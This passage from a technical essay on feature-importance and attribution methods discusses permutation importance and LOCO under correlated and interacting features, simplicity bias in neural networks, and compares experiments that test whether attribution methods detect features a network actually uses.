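Another of their simulations, with 100 features, comes closer to the hard case. Its target includes the products X1·X11 and X41·X51, and the correlation between features k places apart is ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.3, the two features in each product have a correlation of about 0.000006, so the products are almost pure interactions, which are hard for greedy trees to detect among so many other features. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.35 and each feature in the products is informative alone.

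Reyero Lobo and colleagues ran both versions but illustrate their results with ρ = 0.9, because strong correlation makes it hardest to keep irrelevant features at zero, even though weak correlation makes interacting features harder to find. They also report permutation importance averaged over all the relevant features in a simulation, so a model could miss all four interacting features and still have a positive average because of the three that act alone. The experiment supports the claim that irrelevant features score close to zero across model families, but it can't establish that every relevant feature scores above zero.

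These permutation tests included TabICL, a recent deep network that predicts the rows of a new table from examples supplied as input. Its results agreed with those of the other models, but they exclude the simulations with 100 features.

On the bicycle rental data, the measures that satisfy the axiom gave the year a score near zero for all four kinds of model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement does not prove the year is irrelevant, because the models might all have failed to use it. They therefore added an artificial feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features but contained no new information about rentals. Permutation importance gave it a score of zero, but LOCO, whose estimates vary more between runs, often did not.

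The comparison applies the same measures to different models but leaves out MDI, so it doesn't test a forest's split scores against attribution scores from a network trained on the same data.

### Features that the network never learned

A strongly relevant feature can score zero because the attribution method failed or because the network does not use it. In the second case, a better attribution method would not help.

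Networks can ignore useful features even when they predict well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half alone determined the label. The trained networks classified new images almost perfectly. Randomly swapping the photographs between images did not change their accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to chance. The networks had learned only the digits, the simpler feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

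In these data neither half is strongly relevant, because each makes the other redundant. The result resembles masking in a forest. But Shah and colleagues also found that the bias can persist when the simpler feature is less predictive than the complex one. The complex feature then carries information that the simple one lacks, and the network still does not use it.

A network that doesn't use a strongly relevant feature has higher excess loss, which a researcher can measure on simulated data, while leaving out a redundant feature may not raise the loss at all. A network that can learn XOR, which greedy trees miss, may still fail to use a complex feature when a simple one is available.

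The experiments differ in how well they establish that a network uses the planted feature:

| Experiment | Evidence that the network uses the feature | Whether a low score must be the method's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy above a known limit | Yes, for the altered region as a whole |
| Yang and Kim | Accuracy falls when they remove the feature | Probably, but the altered images are unfamiliar to the network |
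| Koenen and Wright | None for individual features | No, especially with small samples |
| Wilming and colleagues | The weights of a linear model | Yes, because anyone can read the weights |
| Reyero Lobo and colleagues | None apart from the importance scores | No |

For deep networks, Zhou and colleagues' design best separates a network's failure to learn a feature from an attribution method's failure to detect it. They judged the attribution methods only on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. Some of the rest may have failed to learn the alteration. However, each planted feature was informative on its own. The same design could test attribution methods on a pure interaction that the network is known to use, by planting two watermarks and making the label depend on whether exactly one is present.

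On natural data, an analyst can only partly check whether an attribution method has missed a relevant feature. If scrambling a feature changes the network's output, the network relies on that feature, and a method that scores it zero on every row has missed it. If scrambling changes nothing, the feature may be irrelevant or redundant, or the network may have failed to learn it. Training a second network without the first network's dominant features can show whether the neglected feature carries information about the target, but not whether it adds information beyond the removed features.
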